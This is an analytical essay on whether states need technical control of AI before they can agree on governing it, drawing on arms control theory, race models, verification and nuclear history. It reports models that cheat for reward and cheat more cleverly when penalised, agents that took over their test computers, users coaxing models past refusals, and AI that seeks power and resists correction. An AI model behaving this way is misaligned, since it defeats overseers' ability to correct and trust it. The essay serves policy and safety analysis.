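# Technical Control of Advanced AI as a Precondition for International Governance of Dual-Use Technologies

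## What the claim says, and when rivals accept limits

Advanced artificial intelligence presents governments with a technical problem and a diplomatic one. Developers cannot yet make the most capable AI systems reliably do what they intend, and rival states would have to agree to limit dangerous uses of these systems and then keep to those limits. The claim that technical control is a precondition for international governance holds that the technical problem must be solved before lasting agreements are possible, because a state cannot keep a promise about a system it cannot control.

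The agreements at issue concern dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. Nearly every technology is dual-use to some degree. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that every modern arms control deal limits something with at least some civil value. With AI, the two kinds of use can be very close. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager 2024) begins with Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina drug company whose researchers used AI techniques to search for toxic molecules. After a few hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many molecules they predicted to be orders of magnitude more toxic than VX.

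Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

### The argument in premises

Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. States that want to govern dual-use AI together have to make promises to each other about their AI systems.
2. A state can keep such a promise only if it controls the systems that the promise covers.
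3. Nobody can yet control the most capable systems well enough.
4. So states need better control of AI before they can have stable agreements about it.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give good support for the middle of this argument, although they address a different question. They ask how the United States, if it gained a commanding lead in AI, could persuade its rivals that it would not use that lead to threaten their survival, so that they would have less reason to strike first. One of the most ambitious options is what they call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that a government takes now to make a later betrayal difficult or impossible. For instance, it might field only AI systems that refuse to help design certain weapons, even when the operator orders them to. But nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably refuse certain kinds of request, and users have often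 coaxed models into behaviour that the developers wanted to prevent, so a government acting in good faith could still break its word.

Patell and Guest do not conclude that diplomacy must wait, because a rival that doubts whether a decisive lead is possible, or whether Washington would abuse one, may need only modest reassurance. They suggest combining several measures that are weak on their own, such as public pledges, officials with a record of restraint and tighter oversight of secret weapons programmes. Their finding therefore applies to one demanding kind of promise, that a system will follow a rule whatever its owner wants, and looser promises remain possible.

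The premise that a state must control whatever it makes promises about also has a gap. A state can promise not to build a technology, and distrust of that technology is a reason to make the promise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts agreement before technical control by proposing to halt work on AI far beyond human ability until developers can pursue it safely. States would still need to control laboratories and chips to keep such a promise, but that is different from controlling what a machine does.

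### Four abilities under one word

The word "control" in this argument covers four abilities.

Control of behaviour is the ability, through alignment and oversight, to make an AI system act as intended and to stop it. For example, a developer has this control if an AI agent told to tidy a database does only that, and stops when an engineer orders it to.

Control of use is the ability to stop people from using a system for harm. A developer has some control of use if its chatbot refuses to help make a nerve agent, however the user words the request. Developers also filter training data and monitor accounts for the same purpose.

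Control of spread is the ability to decide who obtains a system, its weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) or the chips to build it. The clearest example is control over chipmaking equipment. Hickey (2024) notes in *The GPT Dilemma* that only the Dutch firm ASML can produce the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips, that it has few buyers, and that the machines are subject to export controls. Weights are much harder to control because they fit in fairly small files that a thief could copy without being easily detected.

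Verification is checking that another party keeps an agreed rule, as when foreign inspectors confirm that a data centre has not trained a model above an agreed size.

A state can have one of these abilities and lack the others. An AI system that obeys perfectly will also obey an owner who wants to do harm, so complete control of behaviour could give a state the weapon its rivals fear. A state that fails to control a model's spread can also lose control of how it is used. Patell and Guest cite work showing that anyone with access to the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. None of the other abilities provides verification. Even if the United States built only harmless systems, its rivals would still need to check that the systems they knew about had the promised properties, and that there were no powerful systems they did not know about. Better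 alignment would not help them find hidden systems, and Patell and Guest think inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole country to do so.

Controlling an AI model's behaviour and verifying rules about that behaviour, however, draw on the same science. Verifiers of older arms treaties rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds nothing comparable for AI. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to translate a neural network's inner workings into parts that people can understand, but their methods do not yet yield evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive. A developer who cannot establish what its own model will do has little evidence to show an inspector. The argument for control first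 is therefore most persuasive for rules about a model's behaviour. Inspectors can verify a limit on the number of chips in a building without this science.

A state with enough control over the spread of advanced AI might not want an international agreement at all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes that international cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through strong export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights. The United States could then control frontier development through domestic regulation, at least for a while.

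### "Necessary", "helpful" and "stable"

A precondition for governance is something states cannot have governance without. Something that only makes agreements easier to reach, or deeper, is helpful but not a precondition. One lasting agreement between rivals who lacked the control in question is enough to refute the claim that control is necessary, but not the claim that it helps, which takes a comparison of many cases to test. The two claims are easy to confuse because the weaker one is plausible, while only the stronger one would justify making diplomacy wait.

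Even if international governance requires control, control alone may do very little to bring it about. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, believes that national interests, political incentives and problems of timing make meaningful agreements in advance nearly impossible, and that technical solutions can help only to a limited extent. He would focus on improving how states react after powerful AI arrives. Chatham House, the London think tank, blames the race between the United States and China for preventing forums where states could cooperate on shared risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Control may still have to come first, but a government could solve the control problem and find its rivals no more willing to sign an agreement.

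Politics can also make arms control possible where technology alone does not. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book attributes arms control, and how much verification it involves, partly to uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest.

An agreement is stable, as the term is used here, when its parties keep the rule because they would not gain by breaking it. No outside authority can force a state to honour an arms control treaty, so states generally rely on reciprocity, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains. A deal also becomes harder to hold together when many actors have the technology and one defection gives the others a reason to defect. Stability requires a good enough chance of catching a cheat and a response that hurts the cheat, but it does not require trust. A stable agreement can still end. Coe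 and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, count the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 as the most successful attempt at arms control between the world wars. The treaties held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, when political change in Germany and Japan undid them.

### Distinguishability and integration

Whether breaking a rule benefits a state depends partly on what the rule limits. Vaynman and Volpe explain the prospects for arms control by two properties of a technology, distinguishability and integration. They define distinguishability as how easily outsiders can tell the technology's military use from its civilian use. They judge it by physical signs such as size, by whether the civilian and military versions share a path of development, by how states deploy them, and by how fast an owner could convert one into the other. A battleship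 is easy to tell from a cargo vessel, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in a state's economy and armed forces, which they judge by its range of uses and the cost of each additional unit.

Both properties affect how much information inspections reveal. When the military version of a technology resembles the civilian one, other states have to look more closely to catch cheating. When the technology is widely used, a close inspection reveals more than the treaty requires. An inspector who visits a drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones will also learn about its power systems, its production capacity and the commercial products on the next line. The two properties combine to give four situations, and the table shows how many historical episodes Vaynman and Volpe place in each.

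| | Military use is easy to tell apart | Military use is hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow range of uses** | Few obstacles to a deal (2 episodes, such as long-range rockets after 1970) | States need close inspection and can usually tolerate it (6 episodes, such as chemical weapons) |
| **Wide range of uses** | Inspection is risky, but states can largely do without it (16 episodes, such as warships and aircraft) | The "dead zone": states need close inspection and cannot tolerate it (5 episodes, such as cyber weapons) |

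To test the theory, they listed every technology with which states have armed themselves in the modern era. The list has 24 technologies but yields 29 episodes, because some technologies changed character over time. They scored the two properties for each episode, then used treaty texts and negotiation records to check whether the outcome and the kind of monitoring states chose fitted the prediction. They rate 23 episodes as strong support, one as moderate and five as neutral. They found only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol.

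Their most telling evidence comes from two parallel negotiations. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II agreement on long-range missiles, which by then looked quite different from civilian space rockets. Meanwhile, their talks on banning anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet side kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspection might have settled such doubts, but satellites were by then part of ordinary military operations and the civilian economy, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures involved could "create an unacceptable risk". Further attempts failed in 1981–82 and 1987–89. Because the same two governments could limit one technology but not the other in the same period, it is hard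 to attribute the whole difference to bad relations.

The test has weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe devised the theory, scored the technologies and graded the results themselves. They count motor vehicles, which fall in the dead zone, as strong support for the theory, although that entry records only that there were no agreements. The entries for cyber weapons, drones and space record that states considered limits and failed to agree. The more important weakness for AI is that Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that merely enable or improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, partly because states gain little from restraining them. They describe AI as an enabling technology, so their forecast that it will fall in the dead zone and that controls on it will meet "insurmountable challenges" extends the theory to a kind of case they never tested.

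The forecast is still reasonable. Any sign that an AI system serves a military purpose would probably lie inside its code, and a state that opened the code to inspectors might reveal something about every other product that uses it. Nuclear plants are also hard to tell apart from weapons programmes, but they are largely isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, which helps explain why states accept inspectors there. For AI, Vaynman and Volpe recommend limiting how states use the technology rather than whether they possess it. Outsiders can observe effects without seeing code, though they would learn of a violation only after the damage. The advice also implies, though Vaynman and Volpe do not develop the point, that a state needs far more control over how its AI systems behave if it promises good conduct from them than if it promises to own fewer.

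Hickey, writing from OpenAI, made an early attempt to apply the theory to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. He largely takes their high integration for granted and asks at what stages of a model's life an outsider could tell civilian from military purposes. At the start, he rates distinguishability as low for training data, very low for algorithms, and low to medium for compute, the processing work of AI chips. It falls further as models become more general, and cheap fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) can adapt a civilian model for military use. He rates it as high only at the end, when somebody builds the model into military hardware.

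In one of his examples, the United States could deploy the Aegis missile defence system against Iran in 2009 without alarming Russia much, because Aegis could stop short- and medium-range missiles but would have done poorly against Russian ones. The system's narrowness signalled limited intentions. A general model that learns to track one class of missile may be able to track others, so deploying it would not send the same signal.

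Hickey sensibly concludes that limits on weapons platforms are more workable than limits on models. He also suggests a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after the treaty that let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. States would test each other's models through structured evaluations, with allies going first. He half concedes the plan's weakness. Evaluations of publicly available models reveal few secrets, since anyone can already run them, but rivals worry about models that armies have tuned on classified data, which states would least like to share. Inspectors would also struggle to confirm which model a weapon contains, because its owner can change the software afterwards. His one case study is a missile agreement, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, and nobody has tried the proposals he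 draws from it for AI. These problems leave the forecast of a dead zone mostly intact.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman had already analysed the problem behind the dead zone with a formal model. They ask why two rivals so rarely agree on the balance of power their arms race would produce anyway, when doing so could save them money on arms. Fear of secret cheating does not explain this by itself, because a state can always prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect.

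In the model, one state might arm and a rival might watch it. The first state can stay closed, leaving the rival to rely on spies and satellites, or open itself to inspectors. Inspections make the rival more likely to detect cheating, but they may also reveal where the first state's bases are, how good its other weapons are and where its regime is weak. This is the transparency-security trade-off. A deal needs enough transparency that cheating isn't worthwhile, but not so much that the rival would rather exploit what it has learnt than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more transparency than is safe, no deal can work, even if both sides want one.

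In the model, if inspection revealed only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible, even where cheating would bring a sudden and decisive advantage. With good enough monitoring, the watching state is no worse off than it would be without a deal, and both sides save the cost of arming.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off at work in three different settings. Between the wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could see in the dockyards. They failed to limit air and land forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections largely because they would have revealed how low its own military stocks were. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, intending to resume them once sanctions ended. The sites inspectors most wanted to see included Saddam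 Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him, at a time when the United States was backing plots to overthrow him. During the Cold War, the superpowers agreed to inspections for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles after narrowing what inspectors could see. They did this partly with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Researchers now hope that similar devices could monitor data centres confidentially.

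These arms races make up almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off has mattered in very large cases. But the two scholars picked the settings, so the evidence is better at showing that the trade-off can block a deal than how often it does. The two theories also disagree about why a freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964 but a similar agreement succeeded in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing difference between missiles, which had moved into hardened silos, and space launchers, which had grown larger and stayed at well-known sites. For AI, the first explanation supports developing better instruments, and the second supports making military and civilian systems look different.

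### The trade-off in numbers

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let *m* be the level of monitoring, from 0 to 1, and suppose that monitoring at level *m* catches a cheat with probability *m*. Compared with keeping the rule, the watched state gains 60 if it cheats undetected and loses 90 if its rival catches it. Cheating is then worth

60(1 − *m*) − 90*m* = 60 − 150*m*

on average. This falls to zero at *m* = 0.4, so monitoring has to reach at least 0.4.

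To find the ceiling, suppose the deal is worth 30 to the watching state and monitoring at level *m* leaks secrets worth 50*m* to it. That state prefers the deal to exploiting the secrets as long as 50*m* is no more than 30, so *m* can be at most 0.6. (The ceiling is the same if the deal is worth 30 to the watched state and the leak does 50*m* of damage to that state.) With the floor at 0.4, any level between 0.4 and 0.6 supports an agreement. If the technology becomes more deeply integrated, so that the same inspections leak secrets worth 100*m*, the ceiling drops to 0.3. This is below the floor, so no level of monitoring supports an agreement, although neither side's intentions have changed.

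| Situation | Lowest *m* that deters cheating | Highest *m* that is safe | Does a deal exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring leaks 50*m* | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Monitoring leaks 100*m* | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
| Leaks 100*m*, but undetected cheating gains only 30 | 0.25 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Leaks 100*m*, but a caught cheat loses 240 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes |

The last two rows show that, besides improving inspection, negotiators can choose a limit that is slow or unrewarding to break, as the naval powers did with battleships, or arrange a harsher response. If satellites or spies already catch cheats with a probability of 0.4, the parties don't need inspectors and avoid leaking information through them.

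These calculations leave out control of behaviour, because battleships do not act against their owners' wishes. Coe and Vaynman treat arming as a government's decision. They note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, since a state could be punished even though it had complied. An AI system that breaks a rule against its owner's wishes would have much the same effect. In the first row, a state that honestly tries to comply might still have a 50% chance that its systems break the rule, with no benefit to itself and the same loss of 90 if the breach is detected. This would reduce its expected payoff from honesty by 45*m*, making deliberate cheating more attractive by comparison and raising the floor from 0.4 to about 0.57. The deal would barely survive, since the ceiling is 0.6. At a 60% chance of accidental breach, the floor would be 0.625 and the deal would fail.

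Those figures overstate the deal's value, because a treaty that fails by accident half the time would hardly still be worth 30 to the other side. Even so, in this example the range of acceptable agreements shrinks gradually as control worsens before it disappears, and a state does not need perfect control to be a credible partner.

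## Two reasons to put alignment first: survival and workable agreements

The usual reason for putting alignment first is survival, because AI systems that nobody can steer might take control of the world from people, or kill them. A government could also put alignment first so that it can make agreements that its own AI systems will not violate. Writers often treat the two reasons as one, but they require different amounts of control from different people and sometimes favour opposite policies.

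### The survival reason

The argument from survival has four steps:

1. Developers are likely to build AI systems that are more capable than people at almost everything.
2. Nobody knows how to set the goals of such systems reliably.
3. A system with the wrong goals would tend to seek power and resist correction, because power helps with almost any goal.
4. If it succeeded, people would get no second chance.

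Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made this case in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. His evidence for the first step is mostly the speed of recent progress. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he thinks that within four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything. He expects AI to speed up AI research as it has recently sped up mathematics, although he grants that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power.

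For the second step, Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, summarises Christiano's evidence that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. For the third step, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that power and resources are useful for most goals, so a system could push people aside without hating them.

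The fourth step separates alignment from ordinary engineering. In an interview that Reed summarises, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving points out that when developers try to make AI more capable and get a weak model, they notice and try again, whereas a serious enough failure of alignment may be irreversible. He adds that all the evidence so far comes from models that are worse than people in important respects. He takes this as a reason for caution, because experiments stop being informative once models surpass their supervisors, though a sceptic could see it as a weakness in the argument.

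The main reply is that alignment research will keep pace because stronger models give researchers more realistic systems to study and can do some of the research themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* answers that early human-level systems may be neither aligned nor controllable, and that more capable systems are both more helpful and riskier to build. The main disagreement is whether there will be a period when AI can solve alignment but cannot yet escape control, and whether that period will last long enough.

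Published estimates of the danger differ in the outcomes, time periods and conditions they cover. Christiano said that if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real chance is much lower because they will not go that fast, but he still calls the risk exceptionally high. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) repeats Hinton's December 2024 estimate of a 10–20% chance of human extinction within thirty years.

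The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, collects other estimates of the risk. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5–10%. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, gives 75%, but only for a scenario in which companies develop AI at full speed from automated coding to systems that surpass the best human scientists. Christiano says that no such number is based on a quantitative model. Even a 5% chance of a permanent catastrophe would justify a great deal of precaution, so the case for alignment does not depend on the high figures.

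### The governance reason

The governance reason applies even without superhuman AI or a takeover. States use AI in weapons, intelligence and cyber operations, and they might want to agree on limits. If they cannot steer the systems they use, they may break those limits without deciding to.

Suppose two nuclear powers promise not to attack each other's command networks. One of them sends an AI agent into a foreign network to gather intelligence, and the agent disables part of the network to finish its task. The victim sees an attack on its nuclear forces and has little time to decide whether it was an accident. Something similar has already happened on a small scale. Wiblin's introduction to the lectures describes AI agents that took over the computers OpenAI was using to test them.

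Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe several ways AI well short of superintelligence could make such crises worse. Governments might hand part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons to AI. Several have given assurances that they won't, but the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and a weaker state losing ground might find automation attractive. An adversary could manipulate the AI, and commanders who failed to recognise its limits might rely on it too much. A secret cyberattack could leave one side confident of its strength when its systems were already compromised.

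Better control of AI behaviour would reduce some of these dangers, but a government can reduce others by not using AI for the task. For example, a promise that only people will launch nuclear weapons requires discipline in the armed forces but no alignment research. The governance reason for putting alignment first is therefore strongest where a state wants to use AI agents and also to promise how they will behave.

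### What each reason asks for

| | Survival reason | Governance reason |
|---|---|---|
| **What must developers or states solve?** | Control of behaviour in systems more capable than people | Control of behaviour in whatever systems an agreement covers, plus verification and often control of use and spread |
| **How reliably?** | Almost perfectly, because one failure could be final | Well enough that accidental breaches are rare and rivals can tell them from cheating |
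| **Who must do it?** | Everyone able to build such a system | The parties to the agreement, and any outsider who could make it pointless |
| **By when?** | Before anyone builds such a system | Before states promise good behaviour from their AI |
| **What would be enough?** | Alignment methods that work beyond human ability, or nobody building such systems | Rules that states can keep and check, even with imperfect AI |

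The risk of a takeover grows with the number of developers, even if each one's system is fairly reliable. If ten developers each build a superhuman system with a 1% chance of a takeover, the chance of at least one takeover is almost 10%. One careless developer can endanger everyone, even if most are careful. In an arms control agreement, by contrast, two states can often limit what they do to each other without the rest of the world taking part, and they can repair the agreement after a breach. The deadlines also differ. Christiano sees material risk even within six to twelve months, whereas a state that lacks reliable AI can postpone a treaty on AI agents, though it will have more accidents in the meantime.

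A state that controls its own AI systems extremely well could still refuse a deal. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believes that may see reliable AI as a reason to go faster, because it makes winning look safer.

An enforced halt to work on superintelligence could prevent extinction for as long as it lasted, even if alignment remained unsolved. It would not make rules about cyberattacks more workable, though, because armies would keep the AI they already had, which would be no better at obeying those rules. A halt would also be an international agreement, so somebody who accepts the survival reason but doubts that alignment will arrive in time has grounds to want governance first.

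### What rivals do with safer AI

The claim that alignment must come first assumes that progress on alignment makes cooperation easier. Economists and political scientists have tested this assumption with models of technology races, with mixed results.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early, simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 1, a rival's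 success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable it is. If both choose the same safety level *s* and one then cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s*, so the cut gains the team *sε*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the risk of disaster by *ε*, for an expected loss of *ε*/2. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = 1/2, where neither team benefits from changing its safety alone and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%.

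What the teams know about each other matters too. These are the chances of disaster for two teams with *µ* = 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Halving the enmity removes the danger when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and reduces it otherwise. At both levels of enmity, the race is safest when the teams lack this information. But once each team knows its own capability, learning the rival's as well does not add to the danger in these cases, and at the lower enmity it cuts the risk from 56% to 42%. The result is therefore a weaker argument than it first appears against states opening their AI programmes to each other. The teams also play only once and cannot make agreements, so they cannot use the information to enforce one.

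Armstrong and colleagues do not consider what an advance in alignment would do, but we can extend their model to include one. Suppose the advance makes every shortcut less dangerous, so that a winner causes a disaster with probability *k*(1 − *s*), where *k* is the share of the original danger that remains. For the same two ignorant teams at full enmity, a team that cuts its precautions by *ε* gains [1 − *k*(1 − *s*)]*ε* from a better chance of winning and loses *kε*/2 from the added danger. The chance of disaster settles at 1 − *k*/2 while the teams still have precautions to drop, and at *k* once they have none.

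| Danger remaining (*k*) | Safety each team chooses (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 25% |

An advance that removes a fifth of the danger makes a disaster more likely, because the teams abandon half their precautions. An advance has to remove more than half the danger to make the world safer. With enmity at 0.5, the race starts out perfectly safe, and any partial advance makes it riskier.

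Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe studied this problem, which they call risk compensation, in a more general model. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains their reasoning. When a breakthrough lets companies build equally good systems more safely, competition pushes them to build better systems at the old level of risk. Safety gains reliably reduce risk only when companies are already so close to the best performance they can practically reach that they have little to gain by taking chances. Oddly, this means that small safety gains may do the most good among companies that care least about safety.

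The model's developers think an increase in risk is unlikely in practice. It would require a safety advance that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins, as the calculation above assumes. More realistically, rivals would give up part of the safety gain to improve performance.

Gan's model of three commercial laboratories produces a partial loss of this kind. It starts from the AI Futures Project's 75% risk. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept their old speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But the laboratories respond by raising the share of their computing power used to make AI more capable from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66% and about a quarter of the improvement is lost.

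In the same model, a speed rule that binds all three laboratories cuts the risk from 75% to about 6% with no improvement in safety research. The rule stretches the transition to superhuman AI from 18 months to 69, which gives safety knowledge time to accumulate. Gan says these figures describe a scenario, and he studies firms competing for a commercial prize, not states that fear each other. But in this model an agreement does far more for technical control than a moderate technical advance alone, whereas the precondition claim puts technical control before agreement.

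In a race between states, the laggard's behaviour also matters. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. When the states are highly adversarial and the laggard is not far behind, the laggard cuts corners to gamble for the lead, and the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. In a simplified AI race played in the laboratory, participants who were behind showed a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that subsidies for careful developers do not reliably improve safety unless those developers are much more careful than their competitors.

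*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides the strongest theoretical support for the idea that alignment helps cooperation. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm's AI outpaces safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning a pattern that neither firm would gain by abandoning on its own. If the danger is moderate, both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria, and if it is high, only restraint is.

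Faster progress on safety makes restraint possible under more conditions, because a firm that pauses does not have to wait as long for safety to catch up. A smaller danger makes restraint harder, because firms have less to lose by racing. Alignment research can therefore help or hinder restraint, depending on whether it shortens the wait or mainly makes rivals feel safer while they race. Even if safety progresses almost as fast as the maximum speed of development, the racing equilibrium remains.

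Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In this model, information about a rival's capabilities helps sustain restraint because the firms can react to each other over time. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), low trust between rivals is enough to make every equilibrium end in disaster, even though either firm could stop at any time and keep earning from what it had already built.

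Solving alignment might also give the leader something to trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, though whether it works depends on the size of the gap between the two. Methods for steering AI would be natural to share, since a state is safer when its rival's systems do not malfunction. But methods that make an AI more obedient also make it more useful as a weapon, so the leader might hesitate.

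### Obedient AI in many hands

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, took this worry furthest in a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, *If We Solve Alignment, Do We Die Anyway?* He expected developers who solve alignment to build AI that follows the orders of particular people. Unless someone stopped everyone else from building the same thing, which would be risky or bloody, obedient and highly capable AI would spread to more and more owners. Once these systems could improve themselves, the first owner to hide, build up strength and attack would probably win. Peace would then depend on every owner holding back, with no chance to learn from a failure, and sooner or later one would attack. Herd thought this outcome frighteningly likely, though he did not call it inevitable.

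Herd's argument depends on an attacker being able to win outright, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even the first state to build human-level AI could completely dominate the rest. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But they add that mistaken fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis, so the danger Herd describes remains even if the attacker is wrong to think it can win.

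Aligned AI might also help states restrain each other. It could monitor arms control agreements or, as some writers cited by Rendall and colleagues suggest, enable countries to make binding commitments. Herd's owners would need this before anyone attacked, and most of them would have to trust the monitoring.

A third reply is that the number of owners need not grow, because governments can restrict chips and guard model weights. Even if they succeed, aligned superintelligence could concentrate power in the hands of whoever controlled it, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns. Rivals who foresaw that might attack or sabotage the leader first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible if the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate its rivals. Solving alignment could increase this risk,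 because it would convince rivals that the leader's systems would work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing illustrates the same problem. They argue that racing carries several catastrophic risks, even for the winner. Advocates of racing instead see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Solving alignment would remove the risk of losing control of AI, and with it one of the best reasons for restraint, but the risks of misuse and preventive war would remain.

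The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a related conclusion without relying on AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn none that destroys the civilisation that draws it, but it cannot put a ball back. He imagines that physicists had discovered how to make a nuclear explosion from glass, metal and a battery. A single angry resident could then have destroyed any city, and ordinary policing would have come too late.

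Bostrom thinks that a world with such a technology would need extremely effective policing to stop individuals, and global governance strong enough to make every state carry out that policing. He says the danger can also come from governments, for instance when striking first with a new weapon looks safe. He does not claim to be certain that such a technology exists, and he recognises that the surveillance he describes could serve a tyrant. If he is right, perfectly obedient AI would not remove the need for an agreement, because a government with complete control over its own machines could still depend on other governments to stop their citizens from making the weapon.

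## Nuclear energy and weapons: inspections, test bans and locks

Governments could control the behaviour of nuclear weapons almost from the beginning, because a bomb has no goals of its own. This control was not enough to bring about international governance, even in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union took until 1963 to agree on a worldwide limit on nuclear testing, mostly because they distrusted each other and could not easily check on each other.

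### A plan to own the dangerous parts

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson for a policy on atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants: David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, who chaired the group; J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos; and three industrial executives. Their work produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. After seven weeks of study, the consultants unanimously rejected the obvious idea they had started with, a ban on atomic bombs policed by international inspectors.

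The consultants' objection to inspection starts from the physics. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb share most of the same steps, so only a country's good faith would keep its civilian industry from producing a weapon. Inspectors would have to understand each plant as well as its operators did and keep up with new inventions, since they could not search intelligently for a factory whose working principle they had never heard of. A single diffusion plant, which separates out the kind of uranium used in bombs, would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would question staff of every rank, keep track of scientists and see industrial secrets. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a job, and they thought that suspicion between states would itself drive some states to secret work.

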